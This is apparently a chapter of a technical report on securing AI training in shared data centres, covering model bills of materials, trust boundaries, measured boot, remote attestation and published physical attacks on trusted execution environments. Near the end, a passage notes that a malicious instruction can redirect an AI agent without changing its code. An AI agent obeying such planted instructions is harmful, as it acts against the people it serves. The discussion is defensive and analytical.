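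Conforming to SPDX does not guarantee a useful record of a model either. Only the Core profile of SPDX is mandatory, and the conformance rules in its *AI* profile require only that each model have exactly one declared licence, which its supplier states, and one concluded licence, which the record's author believes to apply. A buyer should also specify the SPDX version. The international standard ISO/IEC 5962:2021 corresponds to a version from before the AI extension, so a contract that cites it does not cover the AI fields. ISO/IEC has since drafted an edition that follows SPDX 3.

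The main alternative is CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. Version 1.5 added a component type for machine-learning models, with a model card that covers architecture, datasets, performance and limitations. CycloneDX also has types for devices and firmware, so someone writing a record can list accelerators as components but does not have to.

Radanliev and colleagues add their own fields to CycloneDX 1.5. One records the processor type, the numerical precision and the batch size (how many examples the model handles at once). Another records the hash of the container, the package that holds the software environment. Their sample record lists an Nvidia A100 GPU and 32-bit arithmetic. These details are much more useful than an energy figure, but they do not identify which A100 ran the job or which firmware it used.

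### ETSI's service for model records

Clause 5.2.8 of the ETSI specification recommends that a platform offer a "model BoM service" that lets users securely record important information while they train a model. The records are meant to help users do forensic work and trace a model's history later.

A platform that offers this optional service must provide interfaces for users to submit information. It returns a proof manifest, a file that others can use to check that information. ETSI recommends that hardware derive and protect the platform's signing key.

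An informative annex sets out the procedure in six steps:

1. The training application sends information about the model to the platform's BoM module, either on its own initiative or when the module requests it.
2. The BoM module passes the information to an integrity protection module.
3. The integrity protection module computes a hash or a signature.
4. It returns the result to the BoM module.
5. The BoM module generates the proof manifest from the result.
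6. It sends the manifest back to the application.

The platform never checks the information against anything. If the hospital's application falsely submitted "trained on 60,000 scans", the platform would still sign it. The third step also allows a hash without a signature, which would not meet the clause's aim of protecting authenticity.

ETSI leaves the manifest's format out of scope, and notes that the format needs further research and standardisation before model bills of materials can be widely used. Two platforms could therefore both conform but be unable to read each other's manifests. If the hospital changed operators, the regulator might need separate software for each year's records.

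ETSI also leaves the contents of the record largely open. Its examples include the training and test data, the pretrained model, and the model's structure and accuracy. A deployment example adds information about the training server and the organisation that ran the test. Only the server entry concerns compute, and ETSI does not specify what it should contain.

The annex on threats describes how attackers can exploit such records. An attacker can study a bill of materials to find weak points in the model or the system around it, which makes an attack quicker and cheaper. For example, if the hospital's record named a library version with a known flaw, the attacker would not need to probe for that flaw. An attacker can also alter the record to deceive the people who rely on it.

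ETSI's remedies are to select entries for suitability rather than completeness, divide them into public and private classes, and protect the integrity of the whole. Private entries also get access control and encryption or hardware protection. For integrity, the annex cites the clause on the accelerator's root of trust, but the intended clause is probably the one on the integrity protection module, which protects integrity in the six steps.

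Selective records are in some tension with the forensic purpose of the service. An investigator may need the library version that the hospital withholds from the public, so the private class has to be complete even if the public one is short.

### Two experiments

A platform that runs the training itself can record what it observes instead of signing what users submit. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a platform, built at Ghent University. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data), but cannot submit code or log in to the machine. The platform trains the model in a container with a fixed workflow. It hashes the dataset, the starting model, the trained model, its performance figures and the logs, and records the settings, the container image and the use of computing resources.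 It then signs an in-toto link file and a CycloneDX bill of materials for every job, whether or not the engineer wants them.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record, so the engineer could not later pass off another model as the one from the job.

Producing a record took little time. On a machine with one consumer graphics card, the platform took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3 per cent of the shortest job and 0.2 per cent of the longest. However, the tests varied only the number of epochs. Larger files take longer to hash, so the hospital's records would probably take longer to produce. If each of its 40,000 scans took up 10 megabytes, a computer that hashed a gigabyte per second would need almost seven minutes to hash them all, which is still short compared with a training run of several hours.

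The restriction on code is much more limiting. The prototype accepts only pre-approved workflows for classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) in TensorFlow, a common training framework. The hospital could use it if its X-ray model were a standard TensorFlow classifier, but not if the developer had supplied its own training script. Vandendriessche and colleagues say they restricted the code deliberately, because users who could run arbitrary code might bypass the recording or falsify the result. They suggest that trusted execution environments could later allow a wider range of code.

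The platform also has to be trustworthy. It signs everything with a single key pair of its own, so its operator, or a thief who obtained the key, could falsify a record. An attacker who escaped from the container might also corrupt the process. A poisoned dataset in a valid format passes every check, because the platform records which data it received but does not check their quality.

Radanliev and colleagues asked whether a record is complete enough to rebuild the environment in which a model ran. They worked with trusted research environments, secured systems for analysing sensitive data such as health records. Small programs inside each job listed the installed software, tracked which models the job loaded, looked up known vulnerabilities and hashed the outputs.

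From these records, they rebuilt software environments in four isolated research environments and compared the components' hashes. They report 98.7 per cent "reproducibility fidelity" and attribute the differences to changed versions of operating system libraries. In a further audit, the containers were bit-for-bit identical at three of four sites. This is good evidence that a detailed record lets someone else reinstall the same software, but it does not show whether the hospital would get 1,828 correct scans by training again in that environment.

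They also matched the recorded components against public vulnerability databases. Across 17 workflows, 96.2 per cent of the matches were correct, and the system found 91.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities it should have found. It missed the rest mostly because of undocumented dependencies or ambiguous version numbers. The time an analyst spent on each validation fell from 110 minutes to 41.

In their evaluation, Radanliev and colleagues set out to compare their system with manual logging and an ordinary software bill of materials, but they do not report how complete the records were under any of the three methods. They ran the tests only under controlled or replayed conditions and leave everyday use to later work.

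They also report that their validator caught every error in a set of 25 files. But the validation script printed in the paper would accept a record with an empty list of AI-specific properties, and it does not check the signature. The sample record labels the model "ai-model", which is not a component type in CycloneDX 1.5, so a strict CycloneDX validator would reject it. The experiment makes a reasonable case for automatic records, but its percentages are reported too precisely.

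### A record for the hospital's run

Suppose the operator runs a platform that observes training and testing, and that the hospital adds what the platform cannot see. A shortened record might look like this, with invented values:

| Entry | Value | Who knows it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Version 2.3, hash 3fa9…c1e7 | Developer (version), platform (hash) |
| Training scans | 40,000 files, hash of list 77b0…4e02 | Platform |
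| Labels | Two radiologists examined each scan | Hospital |
| Training script and container | Hashes d41c…08b3 and 90ae…7f15 | Platform |
| Settings | 12 epochs, batch size 64, random seed 20417 | Platform |
| Accelerators | Eight, with serial numbers and firmware versions | Platform, from the devices' signed replies |
| Tuned model | Hash b852…19dd | Platform |
| Test | 1,828 of 2,000 correct, hash of scan list 5c6e…a240 | Platform |

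The regulator checks the signature with the operator's public key. She then hashes the model file that the hospital uses and finds b852…19dd, so this is the model in the record.

At this point she knows that somebody with the operator's private key signed exactly this record and that nobody has changed it since, but she does not know whether the record is true. Perhaps only one radiologist examined half of the scans. The platform could not have detected that, and the signature would still be valid. The signature alone also does not prove when the operator signed, since a signer can write any date into a record.

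Even an accurate record can support a misleading score. If 200 of the test scans had also been in the training set, the model might have classified all of them correctly because it had already seen them. It would then have classified 1,628 of the other 1,800 scans correctly, or 90.4 per cent, and every entry in the table would still be correct. The regulator could discover the overlap by comparing the two lists of hashes, provided the hospital had kept the lists and not just their combined hashes. But she would miss a scan saved again in another format or a second scan of the same patient, because its hash would be different.

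Records can also mislead by omission. The hospital might have tuned the model twenty times and shown the regulator only the record of the best run. A platform like AIBoMGen, which makes a record for every job, would have the other nineteen, but the regulator would have to know to ask for them.

It helps if each party signs only what it knows first-hand. The developer would sign the version of the starting model, the platform would sign the hashes and settings, and the hospital would sign the account of its labelling. In-toto allows this because each party to a process can sign its own link file. ETSI's service signs everything with the platform's key, so the radiologists' work and the hash of the tuned model would appear to have the same backing. ETSI has not fixed the format of the manifest, so a future format could at least mark whether the platform observed each entry or a user submitted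 it.

If an entry was not captured automatically, the regulator still has to investigate it in the ordinary way. She could ask to see the radiologists' work logs, or have another radiologist label a random sample of the scans. If the hospital's account turned out to be false, the hospital could not easily deny having given it, because the account carries its signature.

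## Where do the trust boundaries run inside a shared AI data centre?

A provenance record can show what went into the hospital's run and what came out, but it doesn't stop anyone from accessing the scans while the job is running. The data centre has to separate people and machines from one another to prevent that. The hospital, the model's developer and the operator would each put the trust boundaries in different places.

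### Four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones by function. The computing zone holds the servers and accelerators that train and run models. The data storage zone holds datasets and models. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world, and administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, configure machines and collect logs.

The hospital's work crosses all four:

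1. The hospital uploads its 40,000 scans through a data transfer node in the access zone, which passes them to storage.
2. A scheduler in the management zone assigns servers to the training job.
3. Those servers read the scans from storage, exchange intermediate results over a fast network, and save copies of the partly trained model.
4. Once the tuned model is in service, doctors' requests arrive at an AI gateway in the access zone, which routes them to servers running the model.
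5. Throughout, the management zone monitors and controls the servers over a separate network.

Guo and Tomlinson add that high-security data centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy out a one-terabyte language model. A one-gigabyte X-ray model would take about 13 minutes, so the limit would do little to protect the hospital.

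The four zones come from scientific computing. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) uses them to describe high-performance computing systems and is intended as a conceptual guide. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft set of controls to go with it. The draft takes 287 controls from NIST's baseline for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, adds one, and adapts 60 of the 288. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), published in May, also adapts 60.

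Under the draft overlay, every authorised account may enter the access zone, but in the computing zone users may reach only the servers that the scheduler has assigned to them. Only administrators may log in to the management and storage zones, so users open their files through a file system. The draft also advises operators to give the computing zone the lowest priority for logging, because heavy logging slows the system. But the hospital's run takes place in that zone, and the regulator would want a record of it.

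None of these boundaries separates the hospital from other tenants, whose data pass through the same zones. The draft also permits a good deal of trust inside the system. A user who has logged in once with two proofs of identity may move between servers without repeating the second. That may suit a laboratory that knows its users, but a commercial AI data centre rents to strangers. Guo, Licata and colleagues acknowledge that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. For AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, under which every user, device and program must keep proving its identity and right to access, wherever it is.

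### The three-way trust dilemma

Guo and Tomlinson describe what each party needs: tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and operators want protection from malicious code. An article by Nvidia sets out the same dilemma pair by pair. In the hospital's case, it produces six fears:

| Who is afraid | Of the hospital | Of the developer | Of the operator |
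|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | – | Software supplied with the model sends scans to the developer | Administrators read the scans or alter the tuned model |
| Developer | Staff copy the weights or train an imitation on the model's answers | – | Administrators copy or sabotage the weights |
| Operator | The job attacks the host or other tenants | The model file contains malicious code | – |

The hospital would draw its boundary around the job, including the scans and results, and exclude everyone else. The developer would draw one around the weights and exclude everyone else, including the hospital. The operator also wants a boundary around the job, but mainly to keep the job contained.

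No trust boundary can separate the scans from the weights during the computation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that running a model requires full access to its inputs, outputs and weights. The scans and weights must therefore be in the same protected environment, which must run code that both owners accept. In a design Nvidia describes, the model's provider keeps the decryption keys until the environment has passed attestation, and the data owner controls which inputs and outputs to allow. If the hospital could not inspect the code inside, it would have to trust the developer as well as the operator.

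Fine-tuning makes this harder, because the tuned weights contain the developer's work and may retain traces of patients' scans. If the developer refuses to let the hospital hold the weights, the tuned model has to stay inside the protected environment, so the hospital cannot simply give the regulator the model file to hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave fine-tuning out of their design, though they note that an organisation that adapts a model may count as its owner. The hospital's contract should therefore settle who may hold the tuned weights.

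Monitoring for attacks also conflicts with the hospital's wish for privacy. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log users' queries and the model's responses to detect attempts to imitate a model. They also recommend confidential computing, which is meant to prevent operators from reading the data. If the gateway logged every request to the hospital's model, the log would contain patients' X-rays. If the hospital encrypted its requests so that only the protected environment could read them, the gateway could not inspect them. A filter inside the environment could send the operator only alerts, but the operator would then have to trust that filter. Guo and Tomlinson do not discuss this conflict.

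### The boundaries that ETSI requires

ETSI addresses three of these boundaries, with very different force:

| Boundary | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant from tenant | No tenant can access another's content; the platform isolates accelerator resources and processes AI assets in isolated environments | Tenants manage their own encryption keys and cannot easily infer one another's existence; hardware enforces the isolation |
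| Host from accelerator | No requirement specific to this connection | The platform encrypts or isolates the connection |
| Administrator from workload | Nobody logs in remotely as root; only authorised parties have access; the log service can restrict administrators | No specific recommendation |

The boundary between tenants is the firmest. ETSI's rule about content is in a list of things the storage service only "should" do but, as with the bill-of-materials service, it presumably binds any platform that chooses to serve several tenants. The detailed rules for accelerators reserve each allocation for one tenant and hold that tenant to a quota, but they have the problem of the "EXAMPLE" label described earlier.

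The host is the server's main processor and its software. Vendor X's design showed that traffic between the host and the accelerator also needs protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways for an accelerator with its own protected area to receive data safely. In the first, the host also has a protected area, which decrypts the scans and encrypts them again for the accelerator. In the second, only the accelerator has the key, and the host forwards data that it cannot read. ETSI's informative annex describes the first arrangement and makes encrypting the connection optional.

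The requirements on administrators do not prevent them from accessing the workload. An administrator is usually an authorised party, and a ban on remote root access does not stop one who logs in at the machine. Only the informative annex excludes the root and hypervisor administrators, so the hospital would have to write that exclusion into its contract.

### Weak points

A server's baseboard management controller sits in the computing zone but is controlled from the management zone. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found controllers leaked login credentials, gave attackers full remote access through insecure interfaces, and provided a route into the host. ETSI's informative annex still recommends using such a controller to restore a platform after an attack. An attacker who had taken over the controller would also control the recovery.

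Firmware is a weak point partly because of how operators rent out servers. According to Guo and Tomlinson, attacks on startup firmware become feasible when an attacker breaks into the management controller or rents a whole server without a hypervisor. Vendor Z's design gives each tenant a dedicated server, so the hospital would not share its server during its run, but the previous tenant would have had much more opportunity to tamper with the firmware than on a shared server. The operator should check or reinstall the firmware between tenants.

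The draft overlay calls for operators to clear accelerator memory between tenants. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues suggest resetting accelerators, rebooting servers and checking firmware, but warn operators to balance this against keeping the machines busy. Overwriting 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory at two terabytes per second takes 0.04 seconds. A reboot can take minutes, which matters more if jobs are short. ETSI's isolation rules prohibit tenants from using one another's resources, but do not mention clearing memory when an allocation passes to another tenant.

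Some developers train one model across several data centres because a single site cannot supply enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers may intercept the traffic or insert themselves between the sites. The draft overlay accepts that encrypting internal traffic may be impractical and suggests private networks as a substitute. This assumes that strangers cannot easily reach the cables, which is reasonable inside a locked building but not between two cities. An operator relying on the overlay would therefore have to encrypt the link between sites, even if it left the traffic within each site unencrypted.

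Links within a site can be a problem too. Servers in a training job often read one another's memory directly for speed, and Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues point out that this can bypass protections in the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of scope. If its job used eight accelerators, the hospital would need to ask separately how the operator protected the traffic among them.

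### The same boundary against different attackers

Suppose the operator keeps the scans in shared storage and sets file permissions so that only the hospital's account can open them. These permissions stop another tenant with an ordinary account, but Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn that, in some configurations, root privilege on one computing server amounts to root privilege everywhere. A tenant who gained root on its own server might then read the scans.

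The hospital could encrypt the scans with its own key, so that even a storage administrator could not read them. But the training job has to decrypt them, and an administrator of the host could then copy them from memory. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this, though a technician with a probe might still defeat it, depending on the hardware.

At each stage, the operator could truthfully tell the hospital that its scans were isolated, but that claim is clear only if it specifies whom they are isolated from and what that person can do. ETSI handles this poorly. It adopts the threat analysis of an earlier ETSI report "without change", but lists that report among the references that are not required for conformance. An assessor has to read that report to learn whom the boundaries should stop.

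Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a better example from RAND, a US research organisation, which defines five security levels for model weights. The top two are for systems that must withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. At these levels, the trusted execution environment must include protection against physical attacks. The hospital's model probably does not need this, but a buyer can judge whether the requirement applies because it is based on a stated type of attacker.

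### Insiders, operators and people in the building

The documents differ most on how far they trust the operator:

| Source | Insiders | Operator as an organisation | People with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues | Careless or malicious; encryption can exclude administrators | Trusted | A named threat, without a specific remedy |
| Guo, Licata and colleagues (draft) | Administrators trusted within their roles | Trusted | NIST's general controls, unchanged |
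| Guo and Tomlinson | Staff, contractors and AI agents | Possibly untrusted | Buildings and site perimeter out of scope |
| ETSI | Some limits on administrators; full exclusion only in an annex | No stated assumption | Access control on physical interfaces |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Untrusted with data and weights | Trusted to protect the hardware's signing keys | Protection required for the most sensitive models |

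The two documents on high-performance computing mostly treat the operator as the party that needs protection. That makes sense for a laboratory that runs its own machine, but it leaves out the hospital's main worry. Even Pattern Labs and Anthropic, who want to keep the data from the operator, rely on the operator to guarantee that nobody has compromised the root of trust.

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because they can act autonomously. For example, an operator might let an agent use an administrator's account to restart failed jobs. Staff contracts and background checks do not constrain an agent, so the operator would have to limit what the account can do. Guo and Tomlinson recommend requiring a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

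Guo and Tomlinson analyse only the computing environment. They list supply-chain attacks and insiders among the threats, but leave the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative, along with the site perimeter, the buildings and the systems that control power and cooling. They therefore do not address who may enter the server hall, or how to stop somebody from halting the hospital's job by turning off the cooling.

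The overlay can fill part of this gap for an operator, because its baseline includes NIST's general controls on physical access, staff screening and suppliers. These controls help an honest operator keep out intruders and catch dishonest employees. They would not protect the hospital from an operator that decided to read the scans, because the operator applies them.

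## How does a machine prove which code it is running?

To check the operator's promises, the hospital can request signed evidence of the software loaded on the rented server, since it cannot look inside the server. It can withhold the key that decrypts the scans until the evidence passes a check. This requires the server to record its startup in a way that software loaded later cannot rewrite.

### Measured boot

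A server starts in stages. Code fixed in a chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage passes the hash of the next one to a protected register, often inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), before running it. Software cannot set this register directly, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, and the TPM then calculates:

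> new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. The register normally resets to its starting value, usually all zeros, only when the machine restarts. Malicious software that is already running can therefore add entries but cannot remove the one that records its own loading.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit hashes. To extend the register, the machine writes the old value and the component's hash side by side, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware's hash is 41, the bootloader's is 58 and the kernel's is 23. Somebody then alters the bootloader, and its hash becomes 59.

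| Stage | Original software | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| After the firmware | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| After the bootloader | 4158 → 84 | 4159 → 85 |
| After the kernel | 8423 → 81 | 8523 → 84 |

The final value changes from 81 to 84, although the firmware and kernel are the same. The final value also depends on the load order, so it would be 11 if the original kernel loaded before the original bootloader.

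This toy function is too weak for real use. An attacker who had altered the bootloader could keep making harmless changes to the kernel until its hash was 20, which would bring the register back to 81. That would take about a hundred attempts, whereas the same attack on SHA-256 would take about 2^256.

Nobody can work backwards from the final value to the components, so the machine also keeps a log of each component's hash. A checker recalculates the register's value from the log. If the result matches the value the TPM signed, the log is complete and in the right order, and the checker can compare each entry with its reference value.

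The log can cover settings as well as programs. For example, systemd, widely used startup software for Linux, measures its bootloader's configuration file and, if a user has specified one, the kernel's command line. An administrator who used the command line to switch off a memory protection would change the final value, even if every program on the disk stayed the same.

Measured boot records the software that loads but does not block altered software, so somebody has to check the record. ETSI mentions integrity measurement and remote attestation only in the example to its secure boot clause, so a platform could meet that clause without being able to prove to the hospital which code it is running.

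The TPM is an open design, and several companies make chips that follow it. The latest edition of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* is version 185, from March 2026. The corresponding international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, dates from 2015, so a contract that cites it refers to a text more than ten years old.

### The parties to an attestation

A signed register value is useful only to someone who knows which key should have signed it and what the value should be. Birkholz and colleagues divide this work among several roles:

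| Role | Task | Who might do it for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The rented server and its accelerators |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The chip makers, which certify the signing keys |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | The firmware makers, and the hospital for its own training container |
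| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The hospital, a chip maker or an independent company |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The hospital's key server |

An attestation before the training run might go as follows:

1. The hospital's key server sends the rented server a nonce, an unpredictable random number that it uses only once.
2. The rented server signs its measurements together with the nonce.
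3. The verifier checks the signature against the endorser's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the right one, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. The verifier signs a result and sends it to the key server.
5. The key server applies the hospital's own policy and, if satisfied, releases the key to the scans.

The fifth step is separate from the third because a healthy machine may still be the wrong one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, the hospital might accept only servers in a particular data centre.

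The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report, but it only proves that the server signed the evidence after receiving the nonce. The measurements may be much older. If the server last restarted six weeks ago, its boot measurements are six weeks old, even if it signed them milliseconds ago. The server could also change a moment after signing. Birkholz and colleagues accept this gap and aim only to make it small enough for the relying party. They describe timestamps as an alternative, but these need a trustworthy clock, and many trusted execution environments do not contain one.

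A nonce also does not stop the operator from passing the hospital's challenge to a second, properly configured server and returning that server's evidence. To prevent this, the protected environment can create a new key pair and include the public key in its signed evidence. The hospital encrypts its decryption key with that public key, so only the environment that produced the evidence can recover the decryption key.

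The messages can take two routes. Birkholz and colleagues call the first the passport model. The rented server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a passport. This would suit a server that has to satisfy both the hospital and the model's developer. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier without reading it.

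Defining roles makes the architecture vendor-neutral because only the verifier has to interpret each vendor's evidence. One chip maker may report eight measurements in one binary format, and another may report thirty in a different one. The verifier can convert both into the same kind of result, so if the hospital switched to another maker's accelerators, it could keep its key server and most of its policy.

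This arrangement concentrates trust in the verifier. The hospital no longer needs a trust relationship with every device maker, but it would not notice if the verifier approved bad evidence. One company may also hold several roles. If a chip maker certified the signing key, supplied the reference values and ran the verifier, the hospital would be relying on the maker at every stage. The architecture allows this, so a buyer who wants an independent check has to ask for one.

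### A common envelope

The architecture does not fix a message format. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define one, and their document is on the IETF's standards track. A token is a set of claims, each consisting of a name or number and a value, inside an envelope that protects it from forgery and alteration, usually with a signature. The hospital would be most interested in these claims:

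| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| *eat_nonce* | The random number that the hospital sent |
| *ueid* | A unique identifier for the device |
| *oemid* and *hwmodel* | The hardware's maker and model |
| *oemboot* | Whether the maker authorised the startup software |
| *dbgstat* | Whether debugging features are on or off |
| *measurements* | Measurements of the software |
| *submods* | Claims or complete tokens from parts of the device, such as an accelerator |
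| *eat_profile* | The profile that the token follows |

Lundblade and colleagues advise against claims that only copy one chip's status register, because another maker's chip will not have the same bits. Their debugging claim instead has five possible values, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently", and each maker translates its own chip's state into one of them. These distinctions are useful to the hospital because a chip whose debugging is off now may have had it on an hour ago, when somebody could have used it to change the memory. "Disabled since boot" rules that out for the current session.

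The shared format guarantees very little by itself. No claim is required in every token, and a recipient should ignore any claim it does not recognise. Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum level of security, so the signing key may be in a hardened chip or in an ordinary phone app. A token with a serial number and no measurements would therefore satisfy a purchasing clause that required only "an Entity Attestation Token".

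A profile can close this gap by specifying the claims, encoding, algorithms and method of proving freshness. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, does this for devices inside a server in its *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*. The profile builds on SPDM, a protocol these devices use to identify themselves and report measurements to one another, and puts the evidence in a signed token.

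Verifiers can use the same envelope for their results. In a draft IETF format, the result includes the verifier's identity, the time of issue, and an optional field for the raw evidence. The hospital should ask its verifier to fill in that field. The regulator could then use the raw evidence to appraise the machine again a year later, against reference values that account for flaws discovered since, instead of having only the verifier's original result.

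### Joining a host to an accelerator

The hospital's training job runs mostly on accelerators, which evidence about the host alone would not cover. In ETSI (2023), an earlier report that the 2026 specification refers to, the host and each accelerator perform measured boot independently. Each starts from its own boot code and records its measurements in its own root of trust. A server with eight accelerators therefore produces nine sets of measurements to check.

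ETSI's 2026 specification sets out, in an informative annex, how to combine a host and an accelerator into one protected environment:

1. An administrator requests a new environment.
2. The platform's security management module checks, for example, that the administrator has permission and that enough capacity is free. It then starts the process.
3. The host's enclave measures the host side and creates the environment there.
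4. The host's enclave asks the accelerator's enclave to create the other half.
5. The accelerator's enclave measures its own side and creates its half.
6. It sends the measurements to the host's enclave.
7. The host's enclave verifies them.
8. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two enclaves agree on a shared key, for instance by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. This method lets two parties derive the same secret by exchanging only public values.
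9. The host's enclave reports to the management module that the environment is ready.

Birkholz and colleagues would call the server a composite device and the host its lead attester, which collects evidence from the other parts. In step 7 the host also acts as a verifier for the accelerator. But no one outside the machine checks the host at any step, and the tenant receives no report. The hospital would need a tenth step, in which the host sent it evidence about the whole server, with the hospital's nonce.

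The host could pass on the accelerator's signed evidence as a token nested inside its own, so that the hospital's verifier could check both signatures. Or it could check the evidence itself and report only that the accelerator passed. This is simpler, but it relies on the host's list of reference values. If that list were a year old, the host might approve accelerator firmware with a flaw that the hospital's verifier would have caught.

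### Why combined evidence is harder

Good evidence about the host and good evidence about an accelerator do not prove that the two are connected. Suppose the operator has one accelerator with its protections on and another with debugging enabled. Software between the host and the accelerators could fetch evidence from the first accelerator but send the scans to the second. The scans would then be exposed even though the evidence about the host and the first accelerator was true.

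The encryption key can provide the missing link if the accelerator signs its half of the key exchange together with its measurements. The host then knows that only the accelerator it checked can decrypt the data. ETSI's steps do not include this signature. The measurements are sent in step 6, the key exchange follows in step 8, and Diffie-Hellman alone does not identify the party at the other end. An attacker on the connection could exchange keys separately with the host and the accelerator, and read everything sent between them. A careful designer would prevent this anyway, but a platform could follow the nine steps literally and remain vulnerable.

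If the platform skips step 8 and isolates the physical connection instead, the evidence should show how it does that.

The host and its accelerators may have started at different times. For example, the host may have started weeks ago, while the operator may have reset an accelerator this morning. If an accelerator restarts during the hospital's job, the host should discard the old key and repeat steps 4 to 8 before sending more scans, because the earlier evidence describes a session that has ended.

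The number of acceptable combinations also grows quickly. Suppose the hospital accepts four versions of the host's firmware, five of the accelerator's driver (the host software that controls it) and three of the accelerator's firmware. The verifier needs only 12 reference values, but they allow 60 combinations, and a driver that is safe with one firmware version may not be safe with another. With eight accelerators, the verifier must also confirm that the host has reported all of them. To show this, Birkholz and colleagues have the lead attester produce evidence about the whole device's layout, so the hospital depends on the host for an accurate count.

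Much of what the verifier needs still comes from individual vendors. Each vendor certifies its own signing keys, so the verifier must store a trusted certificate for each vendor and track which keys that vendor has withdrawn. Measurement formats differ because the chips have different parts to measure. Reference values are the hardest to replace, since only the vendor of a closed firmware file can say what its hash should be. If the vendor publishes no values, an outsider can record the hash from a machine that seems intact, but cannot tell whether someone had already altered the firmware.

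One of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* gives further details on reference values and endorsements, which the working group's charter excluded when Birkholz and colleagues wrote the architecture. The draft does not aim to define a message format for either. Lundblade and colleagues call it a lofty goal that any recipient could process tokens regardless of the device's type, maker or technology.

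### What attestation cannot establish

If the hardware is sound and the measurements are complete, attestation gives the hospital good evidence of which code the machine loaded and how it was configured. How much of the run this covers depends on where the measurements stop. If they stop at the kernel, the hospital knows which operating system started but not which training script or model it then ran. To cover those too, the kernel has to measure the container, and something inside the container has to hash the script, the starting model and the list of scans.

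Even complete measurements do not show that the code is correct. Suppose the hospital's test script has a bug that counts unreadable files as correct answers, and 30 of the 2,000 test scans are unreadable. The script would count 1,828 scans as correct when only 1,798, or 89.9 per cent, were. Every measurement would still match its reference value, because the reference value for the script is the hash of the buggy version.

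The code may also change after it loads. If the library that opens image files has a flaw, an attacker could use a specially made scan to take control of the training process while it runs. The boot measurements would stay the same, because the library on disk was the approved one when the machine measured it. A second attestation with a new nonce would return the same values.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Some systems check a running program and then issue it a short-lived credential, which the program can use to prove to other services that it is the approved one. The credential does not guarantee what the program will do next. This is a serious gap for agents, because a malicious instruction can redirect an agent without changing any code.

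Nor does attestation reveal silent data corruption, because a faulty accelerator can still run exactly the approved code.

An attacker can also avoid altering any code by installing an earlier firmware release that has a known flaw but still carries the maker's valid signature. Arm's *Base Boot Security Requirements* (2025) added a rule against such rollback attacks in July 2025. A verifier can also catch them if someone keeps its reference values up to date by removing old releases.

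### Attackers with physical access

All of this assumes the signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the leading commercial trusted execution environments. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) and *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on machines with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on current servers in October. With equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. They also showed that stolen keys could undermine the protection of Nvidia's accelerators, which relies partly on evidence about the host.

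Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their products' threat models. That fairly describes what they had promised, but the operator the hospital distrusts has physical possession of the machine. The hospital therefore gets good protection against an administrator at a keyboard and much weaker protection against a technician in the server hall.

The 2025 attacks showed that the hardware enclaves researchers examined are not tamper-proof against physical access. Some published advice is too optimistic about this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* cites but does not test a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof in this way.

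The theft of an attestation key does more damage than the theft of one patient's scans. Whoever has the key can sign evidence for a machine with no protection, and a remote verifier cannot distinguish that evidence from genuine evidence. The maker can revoke the key if it learns of the theft, but this casts doubt on genuine evidence signed with the key earlier. If somebody stole the key of the hospital's server six months after the training run, the regulator would need independent proof that the hospital's evidence was signed before the theft.

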